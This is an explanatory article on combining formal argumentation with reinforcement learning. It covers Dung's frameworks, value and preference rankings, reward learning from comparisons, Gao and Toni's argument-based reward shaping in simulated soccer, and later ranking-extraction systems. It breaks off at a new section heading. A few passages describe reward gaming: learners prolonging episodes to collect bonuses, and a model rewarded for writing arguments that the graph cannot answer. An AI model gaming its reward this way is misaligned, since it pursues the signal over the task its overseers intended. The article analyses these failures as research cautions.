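# Argumentation in reinforcement learning: arguments as a source of reward and of preferences

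## How argument frameworks and reinforcement learning work

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Formal argumentation, a less well-known branch of artificial intelligence, studies how to work out which of a set of conflicting arguments a reasonable person could accept.

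Formal argumentation and reinforcement learning developed separately, but reward is a fairly natural place to combine them. Reinforcement learning needs a source of reward, usually human judgement about which behaviour is good. People disagree about that, and a single expert's rules of thumb often conflict. Since 2012, a few research groups have used formal argumentation to resolve such conflicts and have made the result part of the training signal, first in simulated soccer and by 2026 in the training of language models.

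### States, actions and Q-values

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the learner, or agent, can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities of where each action leads, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, gives an example with three states and two actions. In one of the states, the first action can take the agent back to the start and earn it 5 points, while the second leaves it where it is 95% of the time and moves it onward the other 5%. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

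The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and training aims to find a policy whose expected return is as high as possible from every state. Most methods alternate between estimating how well the current policy does and switching to the actions estimated to be best, two steps that *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) summarises.

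Those estimates are usually Q-values. The ideal Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew all of them would have nothing left to work out; it would look up the current state and take the action with the highest number. In practice it starts with arbitrary numbers and corrects them. After each step from $s$ to a new state $s'$ with reward $r$, the popular method called Q-learning makes the change

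$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the step earned a reward of 5, and the best action in the new state has a Q-value of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the step now looks worth $5 + 9 = 14$, which is 12 more than the estimate. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the estimate moves half of the way, to 8. (The agent also has to take a random action now and then, or it would never find out that some neglected action was better.)

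The value of a state depends on the values of the states it leads to, so a reward influences choices many steps earlier. A mistaken reward spreads the same way, and the algorithm has no independent standard for detecting the mistake.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

The reward function is easy to write for a game with a score, but not for most other tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula would probably reward behaviour that ruins the egg. They proposed learning the reward from people who can recognise good behaviour even if they can't define it.

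Their procedure has three parts, which run at the same time. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward currently predicted by a neural network, the reward model. The system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The reward model then adjusts its predictions to fit all the answers so far. In the experiments with human labellers, contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair, and a task needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good reward formula.

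The step from "this clip is better" to a number uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Add up the predicted reward over each clip to get totals $R_1$ and $R_2$. The model's probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

If the totals for two clips are 3 and 2, the predicted probability that a person picks the first is $20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4)$, or about 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if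 they pick the second, which leads to a larger correction. The version that Christiano and colleagues ran also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and keeps one careless click from distorting the fit.

Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same 0.73 because only the difference matters, so the fitted reward has no natural zero. A textbook chapter in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, which doesn't imply that human values lie on one numerical scale. This limitation matters most when labellers disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons doesn't recover a neutral human preference. The resulting score depends on which pairs the researchers sampled, how they modelled the labels and which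 loss function they chose.

Learning from human comparisons became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one of several components in the later training of language models, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. It has never included the reasons behind the comparisons, which is the main criticism in *Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022). The paper argues that without reasoning about why someone preferred a behaviour, the reward model can base its rewards on an accidental feature of the examples, and that the obvious remedy, collecting more comparisons, is expensive.

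### Attack, defence and extensions

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the basic model of formal argumentation. In this model, an argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. The content of the arguments does not affect which ones are accepted, so a framework can be drawn as a graph with arguments as dots and attacks as arrows.

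In Dung's opening example, two people from warring countries argue about who is blocking peace talks. The first speaker blames the second's government for not recognising his own. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first answers that the second's government is a terrorist one, which would justify refusing to recognise it. The first two arguments attack each other, the third attacks the second, and nothing attacks the third. Both of the first speaker's arguments therefore stand, and he wins. Dung's definitions are meant to capture this principle, that whoever has the last word wins, for any number of arguments in any arrangement.

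A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. A set defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. Roughly, it is a position that someone could hold without contradiction and with an answer to every objection in the framework. An extension is a set of arguments that one can accept together under a stated rule, called a semantics. Two of Dung's semantics matter here.

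The grounded extension is the cautious one. Start with the arguments that nothing attacks. Add every argument that this set defends, then every argument that the enlarged set defends, and carry on until nothing new comes in. The result is unique, and it may be empty. A preferred extension is the bold one: an admissible set that cannot take in any further argument and stay admissible. There is always at least one, and there may be several. (Both rules give a plain yes or no to each argument; other semantics assign a graded strength instead.)

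Alcaraz works through a graph of four arguments in which $b$ attacks $a$, $c$ attacks $b$, and $d$ attacks both $a$ and $c$.

- Nothing attacks $d$, so $d$ goes in first.
- The only attacker of $b$ is $c$, and $d$ attacks $c$. So $d$ defends $b$, and $b$ goes in.
- $c$ stays out, because nothing answers $d$'s attack on it.
- $a$ stays out too. It has two attackers, $b$ and $d$, and both of them stand.

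The grounded extension is therefore $\{b, d\}$, which is also the only preferred extension. Without $d$, nothing attacks $c$, so $c$ is accepted. Because $c$ attacks $b$, $b$ is rejected, which allows $a$ to be accepted. The grounded extension becomes $\{a, c\}$, so removing $d$ reverses the status of all three remaining arguments.

This graph has no cycles, and in such graphs the two rules always agree. Cycles are where they part. Gao and Toni (2014), in *Argumentation Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, use the smallest possible case:

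- $a$: we should eat at home tonight
- $b$: we should go out to a restaurant tonight

When arguments $a$ and $b$ attack each other, the cautious procedure has no unattacked argument to start from, so the grounded extension is empty and a cautious reasoner accepts neither. But $\{a\}$ defends itself by attacking $b$, and $\{b\}$ defends itself by attacking $a$, so there are two preferred extensions and a bold reasoner can accept either argument.

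Neither outcome is much use for training, because an empty extension contains no recommendation to reward, and two extensions with opposite recommendations leave the choice open. Alcaraz advises using preferred extensions when a graph may contain cycles or mutual attacks, since grounded ones can then work poorly, but something still has to choose among the preferred extensions. Using them can also take more computing time. A program can find the grounded extension quickly even in a large graph, whereas deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension is NP-complete in general, which means that no method is known to be fast in every case. This matters in practice because an agent may need a verdict at each of many thousands of training steps.

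### Breaking ties with values or preferences

One remedy is to ask which value each argument promotes. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), starts from disputes in which both sides have their facts right. For example, one party wants higher taxes to promote equality, and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise. Each accepts that the other's policy would work as promised, and both value equality and enterprise. They disagree about which is more important, and no further fact will settle that.

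A value-based framework adds to Dung's framework a label on each argument for the value it promotes, and a ranking of the values. Bench-Capon calls the holder of a particular ranking an audience. An attack succeeds unless its target promotes a value that the audience ranks above the attacker's value. It therefore succeeds if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience ranks neither value above the other. One then deletes the failed attacks and computes extensions as Dung does.

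Gao and Toni apply this to the choice of where to eat dinner. Eating at home ($a$) promotes the value "cheap", and eating at the restaurant ($b$) promotes "time-saving". For someone who ranks cheap above time-saving, $b$'s attack on $a$ fails, while $a$'s attack on $b$ still succeeds. Nothing now successfully attacks $a$, so the grounded extension changes from empty to $\{a\}$. With the opposite ranking, it is $\{b\}$.

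People who rank values in opposite ways can still accept some of the same arguments. In another of Bench-Capon's examples, $A$ attacks $B$ and $B$ attacks $C$. $A$ promotes a value called red, and $B$ and $C$ promote one called blue. An audience that puts red first accepts $A$ and $C$. An audience that puts blue first accepts $A$ and $B$, because $A$'s attack on $B$ fails when $B$'s value ranks higher. Both audiences accept $A$, and a system built on such shared arguments would not have to favor either ranking.

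A ranking of values is not always enough either. Bench-Capon shows that if the audience ranks all the values involved, there is a single, non-empty preferred extension as long as no cycle consists entirely of arguments for the same value. If both dinner arguments had been about saving money, for example, the tie would have remained.

A preference-based framework orders the arguments directly instead of ranking values. In *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation* (Amgoud and Cayrol, 2013; first presented in 1998), an attack fails if its target is preferred to the attacker. If someone prefers argument $a$ to argument $b$, $b$'s attack fails and the result is $\{a\}$, as before, with no mention of money or time. The order can come from any source; Amgoud and Cayrol derive it from how certain each argument's premises are. Bench-Capon notes that his own framework becomes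 a preference-based one if every argument may have its own value, so the practical difference is mostly in how much someone has to specify. Ranking a few values can settle conflicts among dozens of arguments, while an order over the arguments has to cover them one by one or come from some further rule.

Deleting attacks can make the framework accept conflicting arguments together, as one of Amgoud and Cayrol's examples shows. Let $A$ attack $B$ and $B$ attack $C$, with no attacks in the other direction, and let $B$ be preferable to $A$ and $C$ to $B$. Both attacks fail, so no attacks remain and the framework accepts all three arguments. Their definition allows this because each attacked argument is preferable to its attacker. For choosing an action, it would be awkward if $A$ and $B$ recommended different ones. The problem does not arise when every attack is mutual, as in the dinner case,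 because the stronger argument's attack on the weaker one always survives.

### Where an argument's outcome can enter training

Once a framework has produced a verdict, there are three places in reinforcement learning to put it.

During training, an agent can receive a bonus for actions that accepted arguments recommend, in addition to the task's own reward. This is a form of reward shaping, which uses extra reward to guide learning. Gao and Toni do this with arguments written by people who know soccer, and they use value-based frameworks because expert advice can be wrong or contradict itself.

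The verdict can also supply preference labels. Ward and colleagues treat recorded segments of an agent's behaviour as arguments and use the extensions to infer preferences for many more pairs from a small number of human comparisons. The rest follows the method of Christiano and colleagues, including the Bradley–Terry formula, except that no person has looked at most of the pairs.

The verdict on the arguments can also determine the reward. In an earlier system on which Alcaraz's thesis builds, several judging programs, each responsible for one moral value, evaluate the situation after every action. Each program computes which arguments for and against the agent's conduct survive and sets a reward accordingly. The system then combines these rewards with the reward for the task.

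The three differ in how much damage a bad argument can do. The task reward can still correct a misguided bonus, so the likely result is slower learning. The reward model will learn from a wrong label and generalise the error to behaviour that nobody compared. A wrong judgement is part of the reward the agent learns to maximise, and a more capable agent will maximise it more thoroughly.

The converse project uses reinforcement learning to teach a program how to win arguments. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Rago, Čyras and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes argumentation that serves machine learning from machine learning that serves argumentation, and this project belongs to the second category.

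### Given and generated arguments

All the definitions above start from a set of arguments and don't cover where it comes from. Given arguments are those whose content is fixed before the reasoning starts. Often an expert writes them. Rago and colleagues surveyed attempts to improve machine learning with argumentation and found that the benefits typically depend on a user or expert being available to add rules or preferences. A fixed procedure can also produce given arguments. In the work of Ward and colleagues, the arguments are recordings of an agent moving about, and the procedure determines beforehand what counts as an argument and when two of them attack each other.

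Generated arguments are composed by a trained model for a specific case. For example, a language model might read a question and write a reason for preferring one answer. Dung's framework treats these arguments like any others. It does not take their content into account, so it can compute the grounded extension of a graph even if many of the arguments in it are false.

A person can read an expert's list of rules, or a recipe, before training begins, along with the attacks and the ranking of values. With generated arguments there is no such list to check, and often a model has to identify the attacks too. In the four-argument graph, whoever could add $d$ could determine which of the other arguments survive. If a model writes the arguments and its reward depends on which of them survive, training will favour arguments like $d$, to which the framework contains no reply. Some of those will have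 no reply because they are true, and others only because the graph happens not to include one.

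## Expert arguments as extra reward in simulated soccer

In the earliest systems in this line of research, the arguments were a handful of rules about soccer that the researchers wrote themselves. The researchers tested these systems on Keepaway, a small game inside the RoboCup soccer simulator that Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann (2005) had used to study reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway*. One team, the keepers, tries to hold on to the ball within a limited area, and the other team, the takers, tries to win it. In *Argumentation-Based Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway*, Gao, Toni and Craven (2012) gave arguments to the keeper with the ball, the only player that was learning, and it ended up playing better than the same learner without them. Both teams learned at once in a 2013 follow-up, but Gao and Toni later noted that it had no theoretical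 analysis and showed only one performance of each strategy. According to Gao's 2014 talk *How to Coach Robots to Play Soccer*, play in that study settled down sooner when both teams used arguments but ended at a similar level.

Their 2014 method, Argumentation Accelerated Reinforcement Learning, goes back to a single learning team and adds proofs and repeated experiments.

### The Takeaway game

Takeaway is a version of Keepaway in which the takers learn instead of the keepers. Iscen and Erogul (2008) proposed it in *A New Perspective to the Keepaway Soccer* because most learning keepers had trained against takers that simply ran at the ball. Takeaway is also a better test of teamwork, because every taker has to keep making decisions and the best choice for each depends on what the others do, whereas only the keeper with the ball has a decision to learn in Keepaway.

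In $N$-Takeaway, $N$ takers play against $N+1$ keepers, which follow a fixed program. An episode ends when a taker gets the ball or the ball leaves the field, and the takers try to end it as soon as possible. K1 is the keeper with the ball, and K2, K3 and so on are the other keepers in order of distance from K1. A taker can tackle by running straight at the ball, or mark a free keeper by blocking the path between that keeper and the ball.

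The simulator accepts a new command every cycle, which lasts a tenth of a second. Iscen and Erogul noticed that a taker that keeps switching targets may never reach any of them, so they made each taker stick with its choice for 15 cycles, about as long as a pass takes. With that change, learning takers cut the average episode against the standard keepers from 29.2 seconds to 12.9. Gao and Toni use 5 cycles, so their takers decide twice a second.

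Teams of learners are hard to train because their actions can combine in many ways. Two takers with three actions each have 9 joint actions, which is manageable, but ten takers with eleven actions each have about 26 billion. Each of Gao and Toni's takers learns its own Q-values separately instead of searching these combinations, and the arguments are used to coordinate the team.

### Five rules of thumb and their conflicts

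Every argument has the form "action IF condition", and it applies only when its condition is true of the current positions. Gao and Toni wrote five kinds, each promoting a value of its own. Here they are in order of rank, with short names added:

| Name | Recommendation to a taker | Condition | Value it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| tackle | go for the ball | this taker is the closest to K1 | stop the keepers holding the ball |
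| angle | mark keeper K | seen from K1, this taker is the closest in angle to K | intercept each pass quickly |
| near | mark keeper K | this taker is the closest to K | tackle quickly after each pass |
| open | mark keeper K | seen from K1, no taker is within 15 degrees of K | stop passes to an open keeper |
| far | mark keeper K | no taker is within a distance of 10 of K | stop passes to a distant keeper |

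"Angle" and "near" share second place, and all takers use the same ranking. A game with two takers has 18 possible arguments and one with three has 39, most of which do not apply at any given moment. A game with ten would have 410.

Arguments attack each other if they recommend different actions to the same taker, because a player can do only one thing at a time. They also attack each other if they recommend the same action to different takers, because Gao and Toni consider it unnecessary for two players to tackle the ball or mark the same keeper. A program can apply both rules without any knowledge of soccer by comparing the taker and action in each argument.

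All these attacks are mutual. Gao and Toni prove that, as a result, all the actions a taker has applicable arguments for are equally defensible without a ranking. The ranking breaks the ties by cancelling attacks on arguments with higher-ranked values.

### A worked example with two takers

In Gao and Toni's example, taker 1 is closer than taker 2 to both the ball holder and K2, while taker 2 is closer to K3. Taker 1 also has the smaller angle to both free keepers. Neither keeper counts as open or far. Five arguments apply:

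- 1-tackle: taker 1 should tackle
- 1-angle-K2: taker 1 should mark K2
- 1-near-K2: taker 1 should mark K2
- 1-angle-K3: taker 1 should mark K3
- 2-near-K3: taker 2 should mark K3

There are six conflicts. 1-tackle conflicts with taker 1's three marking arguments. 1-angle-K3 conflicts with the two arguments for marking K2, and with 2-near-K3 because both takers would go to the same keeper. If the values had no ranking, every argument would have an attacker and the grounded extension would be empty.

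The ranking removes only the three attacks that taker 1's marking arguments make on 1-tackle. The other attacks stay because "angle" and "near" rank equally. Nothing now successfully attacks 1-tackle, so it belongs to the grounded extension, and it defeats all three of taker 1's marking arguments. One of these, 1-angle-K3, is the only attacker of 2-near-K3, so 2-near-K3 also belongs to the extension. The grounded extension is {1-tackle, 2-near-K3}, so taker 1 goes for the ball and taker 2 marks K3.

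1-tackle does not directly conflict with any action taker 2 might take, but it determines what taker 2 should do by ruling out taker 1's competing claim on K3.

### The coordination theorems

Gao and Toni prove that whenever the grounded extension is not empty, at least one taker gets a recommendation, no taker gets more than one action, and no action goes to two takers.

To prove this, suppose the extension contained one argument for taker 1 to tackle and another for taker 1 to mark K2. These arguments would attack each other, and a ranking can delete at most one of the two attacks, since two values can't each outrank the other. At least one attack would remain inside the extension, but an extension can't contain conflicts. The same reasoning shows that the extension can't assign two takers the same action. The proof also applies outside soccer, to any team in which each agent should take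 one action and no two agents should take the same one.

Their third theorem is that if a taker gets a recommendation, the recommended action serves the highest-ranked value that any of the taker's applicable arguments promotes. The idea is that a higher-ranked argument for another action would attack the argument for the recommended one, which could not attack it back. The theorem holds in the example above but is too strong in general, because a teammate's argument could defend the recommended one, a possibility the proof leaves out.

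In one 3-Takeaway case, the grounded extension recommends that taker 2 mark K3, although by the theorem any recommendation to taker 2 should be to mark K2. Taker 1 is closest to the ball holder, to K3 and to K4, and has the smallest angle to K3 and K4. Taker 3 is closest to K2 and has the smallest angle to it. Taker 2 isn't best placed for any keeper, and its only applicable arguments are to mark K2, which is open, and to mark K3, which is far away. "Open" outranks "far", but taker 3's stronger arguments for marking K2 defeat taker 2's, and taker 1 drops its claim on K3 because it is tackling.

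That is probably what a coach would want. A weaker version of the theorem does hold, in which the framework skips a taker's higher-ranked argument only if it has assigned that argument's action to a teammate.

### Turning accepted arguments into reward

If a taker in Takeaway simply received 2 extra points each time it followed a recommendation, it could gain by prolonging the episode. Each taker loses 1 point at every step until the episode ends and then receives 10, so a taker that followed a recommendation at every step would gain a net 1 point per step for as long as nobody won the ball. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, cite an earlier program, learning to ride a simulated bicycle, in which badly designed bonuses had rewarded repeating a cycle of behaviour.

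Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is high for states that look promising. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, moving from a state with potential 3 to one with potential 5 gains 2 points, and moving back loses 2, so going in circles gains nothing. Over a whole run, the terms cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by this same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus preserves the best policy in every problem.

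The bonus helps, even though it doesn't change the best policy, because the agent doesn't know that policy yet. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, given the same experiences, a learner with this bonus makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial Q-values are higher by each state's potential. The advice therefore works like a set of initial estimates, which affect what the agent tries first and which it can correct with experience.

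Soccer advice concerns actions as well as states ("in this position, tackle"), so Gao and Toni need a potential that depends on both. They set $\Phi(s,a)$ to 2 if the grounded extension recommends action $a$ to the taker in state $s$, and to 0 otherwise. The extra reward at step $t$ comes from a variant called look-back advice:

$$F_t = \Phi(s_t,a_t) - \gamma^{-1}\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The first term is a bonus for following the current recommendation. The second subtracts the previous step's bonus. With $\gamma = 1$, a taker that follows two recommendations, ignores one and then follows another receives $+2$, $0$, $-2$ and $+2$. So it can't accumulate extra reward by following advice for a long time.

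The takers learn with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that corrects each estimate by looking at the action the agent actually picks next, not at the best one available. With the extra reward included, the error that drives each correction is

$$\delta = r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t) + F_t$$

(The full algorithm, SARSA(λ), also passes part of each correction back to earlier choices in the episode.)

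### How far the guarantee carries over

The result of Ng and colleagues is for potentials that depend only on the state, and for a single learner. Takeaway has neither.

If you add up the look-back rewards from any step onwards in an endless game, everything cancels except $-\gamma^{-1}\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, the amount subtracted for the previous action. The agent can no longer change that action, so this term shouldn't affect what it does next. That argument would be enough for a learner that compared whole returns. But SARSA relies partly on the Q-value of the next state and action, which is an average over all the ways of getting there, so the subtraction built into that estimate need not match the bonus just added. Gao and Toni therefore rely on experiments, in which look-back learners have converged whatever the potentials, though how fast they do so depends heavily on them. In the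 algorithm as Gao and Toni print it, an episode also stops before the last bonus is subtracted, so the agent gets slightly more reward for finishing on a recommended action.

For a team of learners, the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based rewards do not change the set of equilibria, however many agents receive them. They proved this for potentials over states and expected, but did not prove, that it extends to advice about actions. Most games have more than one equilibrium, so the extra reward can still affect which one the team reaches.

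They showed this with a small game for two agents. The first agent can take a safe route worth 9 points or a risky one, where both agents then pick an action. They get 10 points if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Over 100 repetitions, agents without extra reward learned to coordinate 72% of the time. A well-chosen potential raised this to 100%. A potential that encouraged mismatches lowered it to 0%, and the agents took the safe route instead. They never settled on mismatching, since that isn't an equilibrium. Agents did learn to mismatch when they got bonuses for it that were not potential-based.

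So a misguided bonus can slow a team's learning and even make its play permanently worse. Good arguments may instead lead the team to a better final policy than it would have found without them.

### The experiment

Gao and Toni ran 2-Takeaway and 3-Takeaway on a 40×40 field, with 30 independent runs and up to 40 hours of learning time. They compared three teams of takers. The first learned by plain SARSA, and the second by SARSA with the argument-based reward. The third didn't learn. Its takers followed a recommendation if they had one and otherwise went for the ball.

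Gao and Toni measured performance by average episode length, where shorter was better. Episodes lasted between 9 and 16 seconds with two takers and between 6 and 13 seconds with three. In both games, the takers with arguments did better than those using plain SARSA throughout training, and their results varied less from run to run. They also did much better than takers using the fixed strategy. Gao and Toni present these results as learning curves with error bars of one standard deviation.

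Gao and Toni also compare their results with those of Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), whose *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway* used the same kind of shaping to give takers simpler advice. One heuristic encouraged the takers to spread out, another made one player the tackler and the rest markers, and a third combined the two. Gao and Toni took the figures for these heuristics from the longer article *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*. They report that the heuristics helped in 3-Takeaway but misled the learners in 2-Takeaway, and that even where the heuristics helped, they improved on SARSA less than arguments did.

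This comparison is weaker than the one with plain SARSA. The two groups used different versions of the simulator, and Gao and Toni gave their takers extra information about their own distances and angles, so even the plain learners performed differently. Still, arguments could plausibly do better because they direct the encouragement to tackle to whichever player is closest at the time. When the designers make one player the tackler, that player gets the encouragement even if a teammate is closer.

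### Why the learners beat a fixed strategy with the same arguments

Gao and Toni conclude from the fixed strategy's poor performance that their method is robust to errors in the experts' knowledge. The method does have a mechanism for this, since a taker that learns from experience that a recommendation is bad in some position can ignore it and lose only one small bonus. They contrast this with earlier methods for cooperative learning that treated expert knowledge as a hard constraint, so experience could not correct it.

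But the fixed strategy has a second handicap, which is its default action when the arguments give a taker no recommendation. In Takeaway, the argument for the taker closest to the ball holder to tackle outranks every rival argument, so the grounded extension always sends exactly one taker to the ball, barring exact ties in distance. In 2-Takeaway, this also defeats all of that taker's arguments for marking K2 or K3, so the other taker's own arguments decide what it does. If its highest-ranked arguments all favor the same keeper, it marks that keeper. If it is nearer to K3 but has the smaller angle to K2, the two arguments tie and it gets no recommendation. The fixed strategy then sends it to the ball as well, which leaves both free keepers unmarked. A learner in that position gets no bonus either way and can learn which keeper to mark.

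It's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from this default and how much from errors in the arguments. A fixed strategy with a better default, such as marking the nearest free keeper, would have helped separate the two.

With two takers, the argumentation framework gives the same advice as a simple rule in which the taker closest to the ball holder tackles and the other marks the keeper that its highest-ranked arguments agree on, if they agree. Gao and Toni did not test a learner that received the same bonuses from such a rule. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that the soccer knowledge helps, but it doesn't show that argumentation was needed to deliver it. The case for argumentation is more practical, since the experts wrote five separate pieces of advice and a ranking without working out how they would interact, and the same five pieces work for any number of players, unlike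 the simple rule.

### Other games, and advice from students

*Argumentation Accelerated Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, 2015) tested the method more widely. In Keepaway, learning keepers played against takers that moved at random, takers that always tackled and takers that followed arguments. In Takeaway, Gao ran the potentials of Devlin and colleagues directly, so there was no need to compare results across simulators. The thesis also extends shaping to a hierarchical learner, which breaks a task into subtasks, and uses this learner in an adviser on household energy use. To test the adviser, Gao simulated a resident, based on real data, who switched on a washing machine and a television at realistic times. The results were averaged over 100 experiments of 2,000 episodes each.

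Gao's experiment in the Wumpus World is the most informative test of who can write the arguments. In this textbook game, an agent explores a grid with hidden pits and a monster. It can smell the monster and feel a breeze near a pit. Gao had students write the arguments and compared the total rewards of the resulting learners. Gao concludes that the method can speed up learning and that people with little background in argumentation or reinforcement learning can use it easily. If so, people mainly need to know the task to write useful arguments.

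### What the experts had to fix in advance

The game is small, but people still had to specify the five kinds of argument, what counts as a conflict, the size of the bonus, two thresholds and the ranking before training began.

In 2-Takeaway, the thresholds for "open" and "far" rarely matter because these arguments rank last. They look like the weak point, since a keeper counts as open at 16 degrees from the nearest taker but not at 14, but they can affect the outcome only when the taker that isn't tackling has no "angle" or "near" argument. Its teammate is then better placed for both keepers, so an error would do limited harm.

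The rules for conflict make a stronger assumption, that two agents should never do the same thing. Some tasks require two agents to do the same thing at once, and for those tasks the theorems would guarantee the wrong behaviour. Gao and Toni leave other principles of coordination to future work.

Each taker also has to know which arguments apply to its teammates. If it can see the whole field, it can work them out. Otherwise the players have to communicate, but they only need to send the numbers that identify the arguments that apply, since everyone has the full list in advance. One player can also do the computation and tell the others what to do. But the guarantee of no duplicated effort assumes that everyone ends up with the same framework. If two takers judged the distances differently and didn't communicate, each might conclude that it was the closest to the ball.

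In the general method, the learner falls back on plain SARSA when the grounded extension is empty, and Gao and Toni advise adding more knowledge. In Takeaway the extension is never empty, for the reason given above, but a single tie in the ranking can still leave individual takers without advice. A shorter paper, Gao and Toni's *Argumentation-Based Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Takeaway* (2014), contains an unintended example. Taker 2 has two arguments for marking K2, one "angle" and one "near", and one "near" argument for marking K3. The paper ranks the two values equally and reports that taker 2 should mark K2, but by its own definitions the tie leaves taker 2 with no recommendation. The reported answer and the accompanying graph are correct only if "angle" ranks above "near".

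If the people who designed the framework can get one equals sign wrong, other experts will make similar mistakes, and larger changes to the ranking have larger effects. Suppose the worked example ranked "near" first, "tackle" second and "angle" third, which might suit a cautious defence. Taker 1's argument that it is nearest to K2 would then defeat its argument for tackling, and taker 2 would still mark K3, so both free keepers would be marked and nobody would go for the ball. Gao and Toni kept the ranking fixed throughout training, and they suggest investigating a ranking that can change during learning next.

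## Learning which expert arguments should prevail

Two later systems keep Gao and Toni's soccer arguments but learn their ranking from data. *MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020) fits the ranking to the recorded behaviour of a team that has already learned to play. *ORLA* (Otero, Craandijk and Bex, 2023) learns it by playing matches.

Both systems play Takeaway with three takers and four keepers, which gives 39 arguments. Both rank these arguments individually and without ties, so when two arguments conflict, one always defeats the other. A taker gets no recommendation only if none of its arguments applies or its teammates' arguments defeat all that do.

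### Fitting a ranking to a trained agent

A taker trained with SARSA stores what it learns as a large set of numbers that people can't interpret. Kazhdan and colleagues' program produces a readable approximation of this knowledge from a log of the taker's decisions. For each decision, it finds the arguments that applied and splits them into those that recommended what the taker did and those that recommended something else. It then gives every argument in the first group a point against every argument in the second.

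Suppose "tackle" and "near" supported different actions 1,000 times, and the taker tackled 700 times and marked 300 times. Each argument then has a count against the other. To order them, the program deletes every count below a threshold that the user sets, which would have to be above 300 here. The same threshold applies to every pair, so it also deletes the evidence about two arguments that conflicted only 250 times, even if the taker followed the same one every time. Where the remaining counts don't settle the order, the program uses a default order from the user. The rank of arguments that rarely apply may therefore depend mostly on the user's default.

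A fixed ranking also resolves the same conflict the same way every time. If the taker had a good reason to mark in those 300 cases, and no argument represents it, the extracted framework loses it. Kazhdan and colleagues measure such losses by fidelity, the share of logged situations in which the framework picks the same action as the original taker. The frameworks for their three takers scored 0.86, 0.68 and 0.84, and the average episode lengthened from 9.55 to 10.71 seconds when the frameworks replaced the original takers. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest giving the second taker a larger set of arguments.

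Otero and colleagues repeated the extraction on a team of their own. Fidelity was 0.99, 0.41 and 0.97 for takers 1, 2 and 3, and the average match lengthened from 9.14 seconds to 12.16. Mean fidelity was 0.79 in both studies, but matches lengthened by 12% in the first and 33% in the second, probably because the taker copied badly in the second study was taker 2. In that study's extracted rankings, takers 1 and 3 each mark one particular keeper before they consider tackling, whereas taker 2 puts tackling first. A player that nearly always marks the same keeper is easy to copy. Taker 2 probably did most of the tackling, and its copy chose a different action more than half the time.

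Fidelity also covers only situations the original team got into. Once the copy of taker 2 chooses differently, the team can reach positions that are not in the log.

### Learning the ranking from play

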